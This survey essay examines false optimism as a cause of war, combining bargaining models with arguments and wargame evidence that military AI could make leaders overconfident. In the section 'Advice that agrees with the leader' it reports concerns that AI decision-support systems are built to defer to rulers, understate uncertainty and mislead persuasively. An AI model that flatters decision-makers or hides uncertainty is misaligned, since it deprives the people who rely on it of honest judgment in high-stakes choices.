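# False optimism about military AI as a cause of war

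## Why overestimating one's chances can lead to war

A government may start a war, or push a crisis too far, because it believes, rightly or wrongly, that AI has made its forces superior. Writers on military AI and on strategic stability (when rivals, especially nuclear-armed ones, see little to gain from striking first or escalating) warn of this danger. Lindsay (2024) argues in *The More Dismal Science* that miscalculation becomes more likely if AI adds to military power without reducing uncertainty about that power.

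The warning applies an older theory about the causes of war to a new technology. The theory's central term is false optimism, a leader's belief that a war will go better than the evidence warrants. The leader may overestimate the chance of victory or underestimate the losses. Political scientists call it mutual optimism when both sides expect to do well in the same war, so that their estimates cannot both be right.

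### Blainey and Van Evera

The best-known version of the theory comes from the Australian historian Geoffrey Blainey. In *The Causes of War* (1988, first published in 1973), he argued that wars usually begin when two nations disagree about their relative strength. When they agree, the weaker side has reason to concede what it would lose anyway, but when each thinks it is stronger, each demands more than the other will give. Lehmann, in *The Paradoxes of War*, a review of the book's fourth edition (2025), quotes Blainey's summary that most nations entered wars with "an unjustified degree of optimism".

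Blainey also held that wars are hardly ever accidents. He examined the origins of nearly every war from the seventeenth century to the twentieth and found it difficult to name an accidental one. In his account, leaders intend to go to war, but they do not intend the war's length, its bloodiness or their own defeat. *The Myth of Accidental Wars* (Pottinger and Turpin, 2024) applies this to Taiwan and argues that Western governments worry too much about hotlines and mid-air collisions, and too little about whatever might persuade China's leader that he could win a war quickly and with few losses.

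Some of Blainey's less obvious conclusions follow from the same idea. Lehmann highlights his finding that a decisive victory tends to bring a longer peace, which makes sense if a rout leaves both sides agreeing on who is stronger. Blainey also rejected the popular belief that rulers start foreign wars to distract their subjects from trouble at home, arguing that disunity makes leaders less hopeful and so less willing to fight. When critics objected that Japan's expectations before Pearl Harbor did not fit his central claim, he wrote an extra chapter in reply. In the preface to the third edition, he compared his argument to scaffolding that would fall if one major timber broke loose.

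In *Causes of War* (1999), the American political scientist Stephen Van Evera distinguishes illusions of victory from illusions of cheap war. Illusions of victory lead the eventual loser into a war that it would have avoided had it foreseen the result. They also make governments bolder in crises, because a government that thinks its rival is too weak to fight will dismiss the rival's real threats as bluff. Leaders may misjudge the balance of military power, which side will sacrifice more for victory, or how strong and loyal each side's allies will be. Under illusions of cheap war, a government makes less effort to avoid a war because it expects fewer losses.

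Van Evera first traces these illusions to conditions that make military strength hard to judge. When the side that strikes first has an advantage, states pretend to be weak to lull their victims. When attack is easier than defence, they keep tighter secrets and race to arm, and rapid military change makes everyone's estimates less reliable. Nationalism adds myths about brave countrymen and cowardly foreigners. Leaders also forget that an attack tends to make the victim more determined and frighten neutral states into joining the other side. People easily underestimate the costs of war when a weapon or tactic is new and few understand it, or when their society believes war is glorious and healthy.

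He recommends transparency over secrecy and deception, because states seldom fight when both sides know who would win and how much each would lose. False optimism is the first of five causes of war in the book. The others are an advantage to whichever side mobilises or attacks first, sharp swings in relative power, resources that help whoever holds them to seize more, and easy conquest.

Van Evera surveyed thirty wars and reports at least some false optimism about relative power before every major war since 1740. He admits that he had no comparable measure for peacetime and relies instead on a general reading of history, in which the more common peacetime error is to overrate the opponent, as the United States did in the Cold War "bomber gap" and "missile gap" scares. Without a count of confident governments that stayed at peace, nobody can say how much optimism raises the risk of war. Hindsight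 also makes the evidence hard to judge. A leader who correctly puts the chance of victory at 40 percent, fights and loses has not misjudged the odds, but the defeat will make any hopeful remark look foolish. Much of the evidence consists of such remarks, some of them made to departing troops, whom a commander would encourage whatever he thought of their chances.

### When a settlement exists

The political scientist James Fearon's *Rationalist Explanations for War* (1995) sets out a simple model that can be used to work out how much optimism it takes to prevent a settlement. Two sides dispute a prize, worth 1 in total, that they could divide in any proportion. If they fight, the winner takes the whole prize and both sides incur a cost.

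Side A puts its chance of winning at pA and its cost at cA. From a war it therefore expects pA × 1 + (1 − pA) × 0 − cA, which is pA − cA, and it will refuse any settlement that gives it less. By the same reasoning side B insists on at least pB − cB. A settlement exists only if the two minimum demands fit within the prize:

(pA − cA) + (pB − cB) ≤ 1

When both sides estimate the odds correctly, pA and pB add up to 1. The left-hand side is then 1 minus the two costs, so the condition always holds. The costs of fighting create a bargaining range, the set of peaceful settlements that both sides prefer to fighting, given what each expects from a war. Rearranging the condition gives pA + pB − 1 ≤ cA + cB. Peace remains possible as long as the sum of the two estimates exceeds 1 by no more than the two sides' combined expected costs.

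In the cases below, B always puts its chance at 0.5 and its cost at 0.1, so its minimum demand is 0.40.

| A's estimate of its chance | A's estimate of its cost | A's minimum demand | Sum of both demands | Does a settlement exist? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.50 | 0.10 | 0.40 | 0.80 | Yes |
| 0.75 | 0.10 | 0.65 | 1.05 | No |
| 0.65 | 0.10 | 0.55 | 0.95 | Yes |
| 0.65 | 0.02 | 0.63 | 1.03 | No |

In the first case, any division that gives A between 0.4 and 0.6 of the prize leaves both sides better off than war. Once A raises its estimate to 0.75, no division is acceptable to both. If the true odds are even, A's false optimism is enough to cause this, without any mistake by B. The last two cases show why underestimating the cost of war deserves separate attention. An estimate of 0.65 is too high, but both sides would still accept some divisions. No division would be acceptable to both if A also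 believed that the war would cost it only 0.02.

Fearon measures the costs of war relative to the value of the prize, so a cost of 0.1 means a tenth of what is at stake. A side that cares little about the prize therefore has high costs in this sense even if it expects few casualties, and it has to be more optimistic before bargaining fails.

### Whether rational rivals would fight

The condition takes the estimates as given, so it does not explain why A would keep its estimate of 0.75 after learning that B is also ready to fight.

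Fearon considers three reasons why governments might hold conflicting estimates of their chances in a war. Emotion can distort their estimates, as when leaders believe patriotic talk about their own soldiers. War is also so complicated that analysts with the same facts may disagree about what a technology, doctrine or tactic will do in battle. Finally, each side has private information about its own strength or resolve that the other lacks. Only private information counts as a rational cause in his strict sense, because two perfectly rational people with the same information should arrive at the same odds. Fearon notes that many scholars read Blainey as a rationalist, but that Blainey traced mutual optimism to "moods which cannot be grounded in fact".

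Private information alone is not enough to cause a war between rational governments, since both would gain by sharing what they know and reaching a settlement. Fearon argues that incentives to misrepresent stop them from doing so. A government that wants better terms has reason to exaggerate its strength, so its rival discounts its claims. A government that may have to fight has reason to hide its plans and weapons, which lose value once the enemy has prepared for them. In Fearon's example, Japan's leaders in 1904 understood the coming campaign better than Russia's did but had no safe way to share what they knew. Steps such as mobilising troops are easier to believe than words, because a less determined government would hesitate to take them, but they can also raise the risk of war. This is a problem for Van Evera's remedy of transparency, because the governments that would have to practise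 it have reasons to avoid it.

Fearon also thought Blainey's thesis too strong. Two governments can agree on who would win and still go to war because one misjudges how much the other is willing to suffer over the issue. Some wars do not require optimism. In a preventive war, a state fights because it expects to be weaker later. Fearon attributes such wars to the rising state's inability to promise convincingly that it will not exploit its future strength.

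Mark Fey and Kristopher Ramsay raised a more radical objection in *Mutual Optimism and War* (2007). They argue that fully rational rivals would never fight out of mutual optimism, and illustrate this with a dice game. Alice and Bob each roll a die and see only their own result. If both then agree to play, the player with the higher number wins 1 and the other loses 1. Neither wins or loses in a tie, but both pay a small fee whatever the result. If either declines to play, nobody wins or pays anything.

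Judging by her own roll alone, Alice should play whenever she rolls a 4, 5 or 6, and so should Bob. But Alice can work out that Bob will agree only with a 4 or better, so her 4 can at best tie, and she stops playing on a 4. Bob reasons the same way and agrees only with a 5 or a 6, so Alice's 5 can at best tie too. That leaves only the 6, and two players who both hold a 6 will tie and pay the fee for nothing, so neither ever plays. Each player's willingness to play is evidence that the other's chances are worse than their own roll suggests. A government that sees its rival ready to fight should likewise lower its estimate of its own chances.

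The general proof averages each side's prospects over all the situations in which both choose war. The two average chances of winning must sum to 1, and so must the average shares the sides would have received in a settlement. Because war also has costs, it cannot be better than settlement for both. Fey and Ramsay assume that war requires both sides' consent, that either can have a settlement instead, and that both know when war is about to begin. They also assume that the two governments started with the same view of what was possible and differ only in what they have since learned. The result still holds when leaders make some kinds of mistakes, such as ignoring unpleasant news or failing to notice what silence implies. It can fail when a leader has ruled out the true state of affairs, or when the rivals began with different assumptions that no information explains.

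In *Mutual Optimism as a Rationalist Explanation of War* (2011), Branislav Slantchev and Ahmer Tarar object that Fey and Ramsay's model lets one side impose peace on an opponent who would do better by fighting. In a standard bargaining model, neither side can do this. A state satisfied with the status quo makes a single offer to a dissatisfied rival, which accepts it or goes to war. The rival knows whether it is strong or weak, but the state making the offer does not.

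Suppose that a strong rival would win a war with probability 0.7 and a weak one with probability 0.4, and that war costs each side 0.1. Either kind of rival would accept an offer of 0.6, but only a weak one would accept 0.3. Under Slantchev and Tarar's formula, the first state makes the generous offer if it thinks the probability that its rival is strong is above 0.6. Otherwise, it does better on average with the low offer. War occurs in this model when, and only when, a strong rival receives the low offer. Both sides are then optimistic in Slantchev and Tarar's sense, the first because it thinks its rival is likely enough to be weak and the second because it knows its own strength. If the first state expects to lose only 0.02 by fighting, the threshold rises to about 0.71, so it may make the low offer even when it thinks its rival is more likely to be strong than weak.

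Fey and Ramsay had already considered a model of this kind. They objected that a refusal reveals the rival's strength, so the first state would rather improve its offer at the last moment, and only the rules of the game prevent it. Slantchev and Tarar answer that the first state chose the low offer knowing the risk, so the war results from both states' choices. Fey and Ramsay (2011), in *Mutual Optimism and Choosing to Fight*, argue that when either side can start a war alone, mutual optimism is neither always necessary nor sufficient for war.

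The dispute is partly about what it means for two sides to choose a war, and it concerns only rational leaders. The state that makes a low offer in Slantchev and Tarar's model may have judged the evidence correctly and lost a reasonable gamble, in which case its optimism was not false. Van Evera's overconfident governments do hold false hopes, but the theorem allows for them only if their errors are fundamental, such as a fixed belief that excludes the truth or a starting assumption about how battles will go that the rival does not share. Anyone who blames a war on false optimism therefore has to show that both sides had high hopes, that the evidence did not justify those hopes, and that they persisted even after each side saw that the other was willing to fight.

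### Choosing among war plans

Planners can overestimate their chances even without myths or wishful thinking. Dan Altman argued in *The Strategist's Curse* (2015) that when planners choose among many possible war plans, they tend to pick those whose prospects they have overestimated. Similarly, the highest bidder in an auction tends to be the one who most overestimated the value of the goods.

Suppose a general staff compares ten plans, each with a true 0.5 chance of success. Its estimates are unbiased, with independent random errors that have a standard deviation of 0.1. But the staff will recommend the plan that looks best, and on average that plan will appear to have about a 0.65 chance of success. With thirty plans the figure is just over 0.70, which in the bargaining example is enough to leave no settlement that both sides would prefer to war, even if the government expects to bear the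 full cost of 0.1.

The error grows with the number of plans compared and with the uncertainty about each. A staff that understood the problem could lower its estimate of its preferred plan's chances before recommending it, much as experienced bidders lower their bids to avoid overpaying. But a leader who sees only the recommended plan cannot tell how much to correct the estimate without knowing how many others the staff rejected.

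## The argument that AI will make leaders overconfident, and the replies

Several writers expect AI to add to war planners' uncertainty and to give leaders new reasons to hope for an easy victory.

Michael O'Hanlon of the Brookings Institution makes the simplest case in *Artificial intelligence, international security, and the risk of war*. He argues from history that wars often occur when an aggressor develops a theory of quick and fairly easy victory, often based partly on a technology it believes it has acquired before its adversary. He thinks AI is especially likely to encourage such theories because it can speed up both the fighting and attacks on command systems. A leader might see it as a quick way to kill or cut off the enemy's leadership. O'Hanlon accepts that rapid victories sometimes happen and that some aggressors are willing to fight a long war.

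Jacquelyn Schneider, who directs a wargaming programme at Stanford's Hoover Institution, puts more weight on psychology. In *Neither Pandora's box nor a panacea*, she argues that new technologies rarely bring lasting advantages in taking and holding territory, but that leaders find the possibility very tempting. Overconfidence can lead them to strike first, begin an offensive or overlook how the technology might fail. She expects the problem to be worst among people with little military experience, because those who know least about a task often overrate their ability at it.

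O'Hanlon and Schneider mostly describe an error by one side. Rendall, Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung (2026), in *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race*, describe mutual optimism. They cite Fearon's 1995 article for this, along with three works on AI: Kenneth Payne's *Artificial Intelligence: A Revolution in Strategic Affairs?* (2018), James Johnson's *AI and the Bomb* (2023), and Amelia Arsenault and Sarah Kreps's *AI and International Politics* (2024). They also cite the last two works for the possibility that advanced AI could instead prevent some wars by reducing misperception.

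This literature draws little on Blainey or Van Evera. O'Hanlon and Schneider mention neither. The political scientist Michael Horowitz, in *Artificial Intelligence and the Future of Strategic Stability* (2026), takes the link between overconfidence and war from his fellow political scientist Dominic Johnson. Karl Mueller cites Blainey in his chapter of a RAND collection, *The Artificial General Intelligence Race and International Security* (Kreps, Brundage and colleagues, 2025), but only for the claim that wars do not start by accident. Several authors thus reached much the same idea separately, but their agreement is weaker support than it might seem, because O'Hanlon and Schneider both argue from the First World War, as Van Evera did.

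### Why AI might raise a leader's hopes

A government can count a rival's missiles, ships and aircraft but has no comparable way to count AI. Sarah Kreps, in another chapter of the RAND collection, points out that the progress that matters is in datasets, proprietary code and private computing clusters, where outsiders can hardly assess it. Rendall and colleagues add that existing measurements of AI are imprecise and often wrong, so governments are likely to disagree about how AI affects the balance of power.

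Disagreement of this kind need not make leaders optimistic, because a government that cannot measure its rival's AI may fear the worst. *AI Will Not Start a Nuclear War, but Humans Might*, a 2026 guest commentary in AI Frontiers, describes policymakers who equate falling behind in AI with a total loss of power, a view closer to dread than to confidence. But it also suggests that a leader who believed his military AI was 85 percent better than the enemy's might feel invincible.

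Planners tend to pick the plans they overrate, which is one reason to expect errors to be optimistic. In the earlier example of ten plans, if uncertainty about AI doubled the standard deviation of the staff's estimates, the best-looking plan's apparent chance of success would rise from about 0.65 to about 0.8.

Testing might not correct this overconfidence. Lindsay (2023), in *War Is from Mars, AI Is from Venus*, argues that commercial AI benefits from institutional conditions that may be missing in war. Schneider notes that an enemy will also try to manipulate the models, their data and their users. AI Frontiers adds that data from counterinsurgency in Iraq and Afghanistan are a poor guide to other wars, and that opposing military AI systems will probably interact for the first time in a real confrontation.

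Poor tests can also make people cautious. Horowitz reports that American forces have been slow to adopt AI partly because they fear they cannot fully validate it. But a leader who hopes to win a war with a system may draw a different conclusion from a promising trial than the officials who must certify it.

Two governments could narrow their disagreement by showing each other their military capabilities. Fearon's explanation of why they often refuse applies readily to AI. A state that has found a flaw in an enemy's network cannot prove it without giving the enemy a chance to fix the flaw. Kreps notes that states can hide code or disclose it selectively, and that a state may put itself at a disadvantage if it is open and its rival is not. Horowitz similarly worries that agreements to share information on military AI could help a competitor make its own systems more reliable.

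AI could also make leaders underestimate the losses a war would bring, which is the second of Van Evera's illusions. Leaders will expect few losses if they think they can quickly remove the enemy's leadership or have machines do most of the fighting.

An AI forecast of a battle may leave out the harm that comes afterward. Renic (2026), in *AI-optimized violence and the suffocation of moral and political wisdom*, gives the example of NATO's 2011 intervention in Libya. He thinks the military result was never in doubt, and that an AI system would surely have confirmed that a swift victory was certain. The forecast would have been right about the fighting but would still have misled anyone who did not ask about the political collapse that followed.

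### Advice that agrees with the leader

Renic focuses on decision-support systems, software that analyses information and offers assessments or options to a human who decides. He takes seriously the argument that they might help a government recognise a war it cannot win. Leaders have often overestimated their chances in war, while software has no grievances or passions and does not succumb to groupthink.

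He nevertheless expects such systems to distort judgments about success more than they improve them. Past wars share no common measure of success that software could learn from. In Ukraine's case, success could mean retaking Crimea, recovering all the land lost since 2022 or surviving as an independent state. Will, morale and luck are also hard to measure, so a system may give too much weight to equipment and money, which are easier to record.

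Schneider adds that people tend to overestimate a technology when it supports a decision they already want to make. Developers design many AI agents to inspire confidence, and the agents can understate how uncertain their recommendations are. She sees a particular danger in authoritarian states, where a ruler who distrusts his officers may turn to AI systems built to defer to him. Calabria (2026), in *Folly, Persuasion, and Deceit*, warns that a more sophisticated system may make fewer routine errors but mislead more convincingly. Overconfident leaders might then believe that an enemy's nuclear forces are more vulnerable to a first strike than they are.

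AI Frontiers objects that political leaders are too confident in themselves to follow AI advice against their own judgment, and that authoritarian leaders are even less willing to hand over important decisions. This is a good reply to the fear that AI will persuade a reluctant leader to go to war, but a weaker one to Schneider, who describes a leader who already wants to act. A leader who accepts only welcome forecasts can become more confident without ever deferring to AI.

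### When an advantage leads to war

A leader who believes that AI makes his or her forces superior to a rival's perceives an AI advantage. This belief does not always lead to war. Much depends on whether the rival shares it, as the table below illustrates using the bargaining model. In the table, war costs each side 0.1, each side has a 0.5 chance of winning without AI, and A believes that AI has raised its own chance to 0.75.

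| Situation | B's estimate of its own chance | Sum of both minimum demands | Does a settlement exist? | Who overestimates its chance? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A's advantage is real and B recognises it | 0.25 | 0.80 | Yes | Neither |
| A's advantage is real but B does not believe in it | 0.50 | 1.05 | No | B |
| A's advantage is imaginary and B does not believe in it | 0.50 | 1.05 | No | A |
| A's advantage is imaginary but B believes in it | 0.25 | 0.80 | Yes | A |
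| The odds are even but each side believes it has the advantage | 0.75 | 1.30 | No | Both |

When both sides recognise the advantage, the bargaining range for A's share of the prize rises from 0.4–0.6 to 0.65–0.85. A may have to threaten war to get this larger share, and B may resent the loss, but B would do still worse by fighting.

If only A believes in the advantage, no division satisfies both sides, even if A is right. If A is right, B is the side that is falsely optimistic, and A may be unable to correct B's mistake without revealing the capability its advantage depends on.

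Fey and Ramsay would expect a rational B to lower its estimate once it saw that A was willing to fight. But B has to decide whether A's confidence reflects a real capability or exaggerated claims about AI. The more people exaggerate what a technology can do, the easier it is for B to dismiss A's confidence as a mistake.

### Wars that do not require overconfidence

Writers often discuss false optimism alongside other ways AI could contribute to war. Mueller considers preventive war the most relevant danger in a race to build artificial general intelligence (AGI), roughly AI that can match or exceed people across a broad range of important tasks. Rendall and colleagues give reasons for doubt, noting that policymakers may dismiss superintelligent AI as science fiction and that the two leading AI powers, the United States and China, both have nuclear weapons.

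Fear of a first strike is another danger. If AI helped one state track another's submarines and mobile missile launchers, the threatened state might feel pressure to fire its weapons before it lost them, even if it didn't expect to win anything. War could also start by accident, without any leader deciding on it in advance, for instance if a warning system misidentified something harmless as a missile launch.

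Overconfidence can contribute to the decision to launch a preventive war, since even a frightened government has to believe that an attack will help. Mueller separates the motive for using force from the judgment that force will be worthwhile, and lists hubris and perceived invincibility among the possible motives. The distinction matters for policy because a state that displays its AI strength may correct a rival's false optimism, but may also convince the rival that it must attack before the gap grows.

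### Nuclear retaliation and hidden faults

In the RAND collection, Fearon, whose 1995 article supplied the bargaining model, disputes the idea that AI could let a country defeat a nuclear-armed state easily or with little loss. The attacker would have to destroy nearly all of its enemy's nuclear weapons at once or stop almost every weapon the enemy launched in reply.

Fearon considers both unlikely. A disarming strike would have to find and destroy submarines, mobile launchers, bombers and hidden weapons at the same time. It would depend on thousands of uncertain steps that no one could rehearse in realistic conditions, and the defender could add decoys. If missile defences improved greatly, a state could still deliver weapons by undersea drone or smuggle them into the attacker's country.

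Even a small nuclear arsenal can give a country a lot of protection. North Korea has 7 percent of the United States' population and a tiny economy by comparison, yet Fearon judges it quite secure against invasion. In his view, a contest between nuclear powers is more like an auction than a wrestling match. The side that cares more about the issue can bid by accepting a greater risk of nuclear war, so superior conventional forces do not decide the outcome.

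This is a strong argument about what AI can do, but false optimism concerns what leaders believe it can do. Fearon also doubts that a leader who believed AI had improved the prospects of a nuclear first strike would deliberately attempt one, because the operation would be too complex and impossible to test. He worries more about each side's fear of the other during a severe crisis. The lack of a test would make a cautious leader hesitate, but it would also mean that a leader who was already hopeful had no test result to prove the plan wrong.

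Fearon's argument applies less well to states without nuclear weapons, or to disputes over territory that a nuclear power does not regard as vital. He allows that in these cases the first state to exploit AI on the battlefield might seize land, much as drones helped Azerbaijan conquer Nagorno-Karabakh. He also mentions that China might try to disable American forces at the start of an attack on Taiwan. O'Hanlon's theory of quick victory is most plausible in limited wars like these.

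Fearon's second objection also applies to conventional war. Once AI improves cyberattacks, commanders will not know whether an enemy has already penetrated their systems. When something fails, they may be unable to tell sabotage from an ordinary fault. He expects this to reduce confidence in almost any complex operation. If both sides are about equally exposed, he expects it to make war slightly less likely. The exception would be a state that could find all the enemy's intrusions while disabling its command and targeting systems.

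Rendall and colleagues draw the opposite lesson from the same danger, warning that a state might enter a confrontation without knowing that cyberattacks had already compromised it. Either outcome is possible. Fearon's depends on leaders taking the possibility of hidden penetration seriously, and a leader who did not suspect it would keep the higher estimate.

### How long the uncertainty would last

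Kreps accepts that uncertainty about AI is dangerous but thinks it could be temporary. She sees the greatest danger in a long, ambiguous period before AGI, when states cannot judge one another's capabilities, intentions or limits. She argues that rapid progress could make the world safer if rivals can follow it through published evaluations, the scale of training runs and the amount of computing power in use. Advanced AI might then help them model a crisis and reach similar forecasts of where a particular move would lead.

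If the forecasts did converge, two governments would be less likely to both expect to win the same war. But the indicators Kreps proposes mostly concern how capable an AI model is. They reveal less about how well an army has integrated it, or how it will perform against an enemy that is trying to deceive it. Her argument also assumes moderate transparency, which she admits some states may resist because they hope to gain from secrecy. Miles Brundage, an AI policy researcher writing in the same collection, disagrees with her about speed because he expects a fast race to encourage developers to neglect safety and security.

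CSIS's *Algorithmic Stability* describes crisis games in which experienced players who did not know a rival's level of AI wanted both sides to understand each other's capabilities. But not knowing made no significant difference to their crisis strategy.

Horowitz offers another reason to think that overconfidence might fade. He describes three stages in people's beliefs about a technology. At first, they often think it works better than it does, which encourages automation bias, the tendency to accept a machine's output when they should trust their own judgment or other evidence instead. Disappointment may then produce a "trust gap", in which they underrate the technology even though it has improved. With more knowledge and experience, their beliefs come closer to its real performance.

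Horowitz thinks the early stage is the most dangerous for strategic stability. Armed forces might rely too much on algorithms for early warning of an attack, or take more chances in a crisis because they believe AI has given them superior surveillance. He recommends training and education to bring beliefs into line with reality sooner. He acknowledges that some technologies never go through a period of hype, and that military AI has produced too little evidence to support even a weak empirical claim about its effect on nuclear stability.

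The pattern is less reassuring for war than for ordinary uses of AI. People can learn from daily experience how far to trust office software, but wars between advanced militaries are rare, and a new generation of AI may arrive before anyone has learned how the last one performs in battle. The trust gap could also produce false optimism in a state that faces an AI-equipped enemy. Horowitz cites the American Civil War, when leading Union generals preferred familiar muzzle-loading rifles even though better breech-loading and repeating rifles were available. A government that underrated AI in the same way might also underrate a rival that had learned to use it well.

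### Whether mistaken beliefs are enough

The broadest reply comes from Zachary Burdette, Karl Mueller, Jim Mitre and Lily Hoak in *Six Ways AI Could Cause the Next Big War* (2025). As RAND summarises the article, they examine six paths to war. Three could involve false optimism:

- AI gives a state military or economic advantages that convince its leaders they have new opportunities for aggression.
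- AI lowers the human and material costs of war, so aggression appears easier.
- Decision-support tools give leaders incorrect or very hawkish advice.

The other three are preventive war, accidents involving AI, and foreign aggression by leaders who want to deflect anger over upheaval at home. Blainey had rejected the last as a general cause of war.

The four researchers conclude that none of the six is likely to trigger a major war directly. Leaders usually try to manage crises, nuclear deterrence discourages aggression, and institutions and human oversight also restrain them. The historical record supports this conclusion. As Mueller observes in his own chapter, hostility between states is common but wars between them are rare, especially since 1945. Even so, AI could make a major war more likely than before, even if it remains unlikely.

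Several of these restraints also depend on what leaders expect. Deterrence works when a leader believes that retaliation would follow and would hurt. Mueller himself stresses that decision-makers' beliefs about the rate of progress towards AGI and its consequences matter more for stability than the actual rate and consequences. He also attributes major wars largely to clever leaders who had reasonably good information and still made poor decisions, and he does not expect AI to solve this problem.

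Mueller takes some comfort that leaders tend not to take large risks knowingly when they go to war, but a falsely optimistic leader may not see the risk. Mueller advises a country that leads in AI not to oversell the technology's military potential when its rival feels insecure. He doubts that the American government could do much to lower expectations, because companies and individuals seeking investment have a larger voice and strong reasons to raise them.

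## What wargames and experiments show

AI can cause a war through false optimism only if it makes leaders more optimistic than the evidence supports and that optimism makes them more willing to fight. Researchers have tested parts of this sequence separately, often in studies that did not involve AI.

### Confidence and the decision to attack

Horowitz takes the link between overconfidence and war from the political scientist Dominic Johnson, who tested it with six colleagues in *Overconfidence in Wargames* (2006). About 200 volunteers played the leaders of fictional countries in a dispute over diamonds. Beforehand, each predicted how well they would do compared with the other players. On average, they placed themselves above the middle, which cannot be true of a whole group. The more overconfident players were more likely to attack. Men were more overconfident than women and attacked more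 often. Players with more testosterone expected to do better, but this pattern did not hold among men or women separately, so the hormone may have had no effect of its own.

The result fits Blainey's theory, but Johnson and his colleagues measured the players' confidence and did not manipulate it. Competitive people may both rate themselves highly and attack readily, without their confidence causing the attacks. The players also predicted their rank in a game rather than their chance of winning a particular war, and they risked very little by attacking.

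Professionals, like volunteers, can be overconfident. *The World Is More Uncertain Than You Think* (Friedman 2025) reports on 63,130 probability estimates by 1,894 military officers and civilian officials from more than forty NATO allies and partners, who were attending four defence colleges and similar institutions. Each official estimated the chances that thirty to forty statements were true, for instance that NATO's members spend more on defence than the rest of the world combined. When officials gave a statement a 90 percent chance of being true, it was true only 57 percent of the time. When they were completely certain, they were wrong more than a quarter of the time. About two-thirds of the officials would have scored better by answering "50 percent" to every question.

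Friedman uses "overconfidence" to mean too much certainty, whether about success or failure. An official who is 90 percent sure that an invasion will fail, when the evidence supports only 60 percent, is overconfident by this definition but too pessimistic about invading.

Friedman also found a bias that comes closer to false optimism. For 280 questions, he randomly assigned officials to judge either a statement or its opposite. For example, some estimated the chance that the Islamic State had killed more civilians than Boko Haram, and others the chance that Boko Haram had killed more. The average probabilities for each pair should have added up to 100 percent, but they came to 110. Officials apparently found it easier to think of reasons why a statement might be true than why it might be false. Friedman suggests that this tendency may contribute to mutual optimism.

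In the bargaining model, an excess of this size would not by itself prevent a settlement if war cost each side 0.1. The two estimates would add up to 1.10, and with combined costs of 0.2 a settlement is possible up to a total of 1.20. Bargaining would fail only if the two sides expected their combined costs to be less than 0.1. However, most of the questions concerned general facts, and officials may be more or less biased when they judge their own armed forces.

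The surveys also measured quick, individual judgments, while governments usually decide on war after longer discussion. An earlier study of 1,514 Canadian intelligence forecasts, which Friedman cites, found that the forecasts were not certain enough. The officials Friedman surveyed did better after spending about two minutes reading about the mistakes of earlier participants. Their average error score fell from 0.291 to 0.274, where 0 is perfect, but this was still worse than the 0.25 they would have scored by always answering "50 percent". Each official took only one survey, so the improvement may not have lasted.

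### A cyber weapon in a nuclear crisis

A wargame about cyberattacks provides the most detailed evidence on whether a new weapon makes people bolder. For *Hacking Nuclear Stability* (2023), Schneider, Schechter and Shaffer recruited 580 players, including naval officers, diplomats, students, technologists and nuclear specialists. The players formed 115 teams, each acting as the cabinet of a fictional nuclear-armed country in a dispute with an equally strong neighbour.

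In the first scenario, the neighbour stirred up an uprising in a disputed region and declared that it now ruled it. In the second, it invaded and considered being the first to use nuclear weapons. For each scenario, the teams wrote a plan, choosing from sixteen possible actions, and the players then explained their reasons in individual surveys. The teams had no live opponent, and nobody judged whether their plans would have worked.

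The researchers randomly gave some teams a cyber exploit that could stop the enemy from launching nuclear weapons by using a flaw in its nuclear command system. They told these teams that the exploit had "a high probability of success", but that nobody knew how long its effect would last or how long it would remain available. They told other teams that the enemy had a similar exploit against them. Some teams faced both conditions and some faced neither.

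| What the team had | Put nuclear forces on alert in the first scenario | Used the exploit in the second scenario | Used nuclear weapons in the second scenario |
|---|---|---|---|
| An exploit only | 41% | 82% | 21% |
| An exploit and a vulnerability | 38% | 92% | 11% |
| A vulnerability only | 28% | Had no exploit | 0% |
| Neither | 28% | Had no exploit | 0% |

No team used nuclear weapons in the first scenario, and only teams with an exploit used them in the second. These results come from a small number of teams. If the four groups were about equal in size, 21 percent is only about six teams.

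In the second scenario, 43 teams described plans to disable the enemy's nuclear forces. Twenty relied on a cyberattack, and another nineteen combined one with other attacks, such as air strikes. Only four planned no cyberattack, and the researchers had not given any of them an exploit. Many players thought using the exploit was less likely to escalate the conflict than other options, partly because the enemy might not know who had used it.

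Schneider and colleagues interpret the players' behaviour as overconfidence. But they had told the players that the exploit would probably work, and deliberately made it more powerful than a real one was likely to be. Teams that relied on it may have been responding reasonably to their briefing.

The teams that had no exploit provide stronger evidence of overconfidence, because just over 30 percent of them still included a cyberattack on the enemy's nuclear command system in their second plan, and many made it central to the plan. Players also interpreted nearly identical information in ways that favoured their own side. They trusted their own exploit, but when they learned of a flaw in their own system, many planned to repair it even though the researchers had said it was unclear how to do so.

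In a later essay, Schneider reports that players with limited nuclear expertise were more likely to use the exploit and to attack the enemy's nuclear arsenal. She thinks players ignored the uncertainty because they hoped the exploit would get them out of a crisis that had no good solution. She gives no figures for the effect of expertise, and the researchers could not assign expertise at random, so experts and novices may also have differed in age or profession. Schneider and colleagues found that some nuclear and cyber specialists also used the exploit.

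The game also bears on Fearon's argument that fear of hidden cyberattacks will make commanders more cautious. Among players whose teams had only a vulnerability, 60 percent in the first scenario and 48 percent in the second said it made them more restrained about nuclear weapons. In the first scenario, teams with both an exploit and a vulnerability used the exploit about half as often as teams with only an exploit. But in the second, they used it slightly more often, and some did so because they feared the enemy was about to disable their weapons.

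Some vulnerable teams tried to protect their ability to retaliate by automating nuclear launches or letting lower-level commanders order them. One team told its commanders to retaliate even if the enemy attacked only the command system. These choices make accidental nuclear war more likely, whether or not anyone expects to win it.

The results may not apply to a perceived AI advantage. The neighbour had already started the conflict, so the game measured how far players would escalate, not whether they would start a war. The exploit could also have stopped working at any time, which gave players a reason to use it quickly. But a government that expected its lead in AI to grow would have a reason to wait.

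The effects of a cyberattack also depend heavily on the target. *Cyber Operations and Nuclear Stability* argues that a network's structure determines whether an attack on it is feasible and effective, and that highly centralised command systems can create incentives for deliberate nuclear escalation. An advantage in AI might come from many modest improvements in intelligence, logistics and targeting, so an enemy would have no single point to attack. Such an advantage would be harder to describe in a briefing than the exploit, and players might trust it either more or less.

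### Trust in an AI's advice

Experiments involving AI have mostly tested whether people accept its advice. For *Bending the Automation Bias Curve*, Horowitz and Kahn (2023) surveyed 9,000 adults in nine countries, including the United States, China and Russia. Participants looked at pictures of aircraft and decided whether each belonged to their own country or an adversary, based on the shape of its wings and tail. They then received a recommendation, supposedly from an AI or a human analyst, and could change their answer.

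People with the least experience of AI were slightly inclined to distrust it. Automation bias was greatest among people who knew a little about AI, and it levelled off among those with the most knowledge and experience. This supports Schneider's concern about leaders who are impressed by AI because they know only a little about it.

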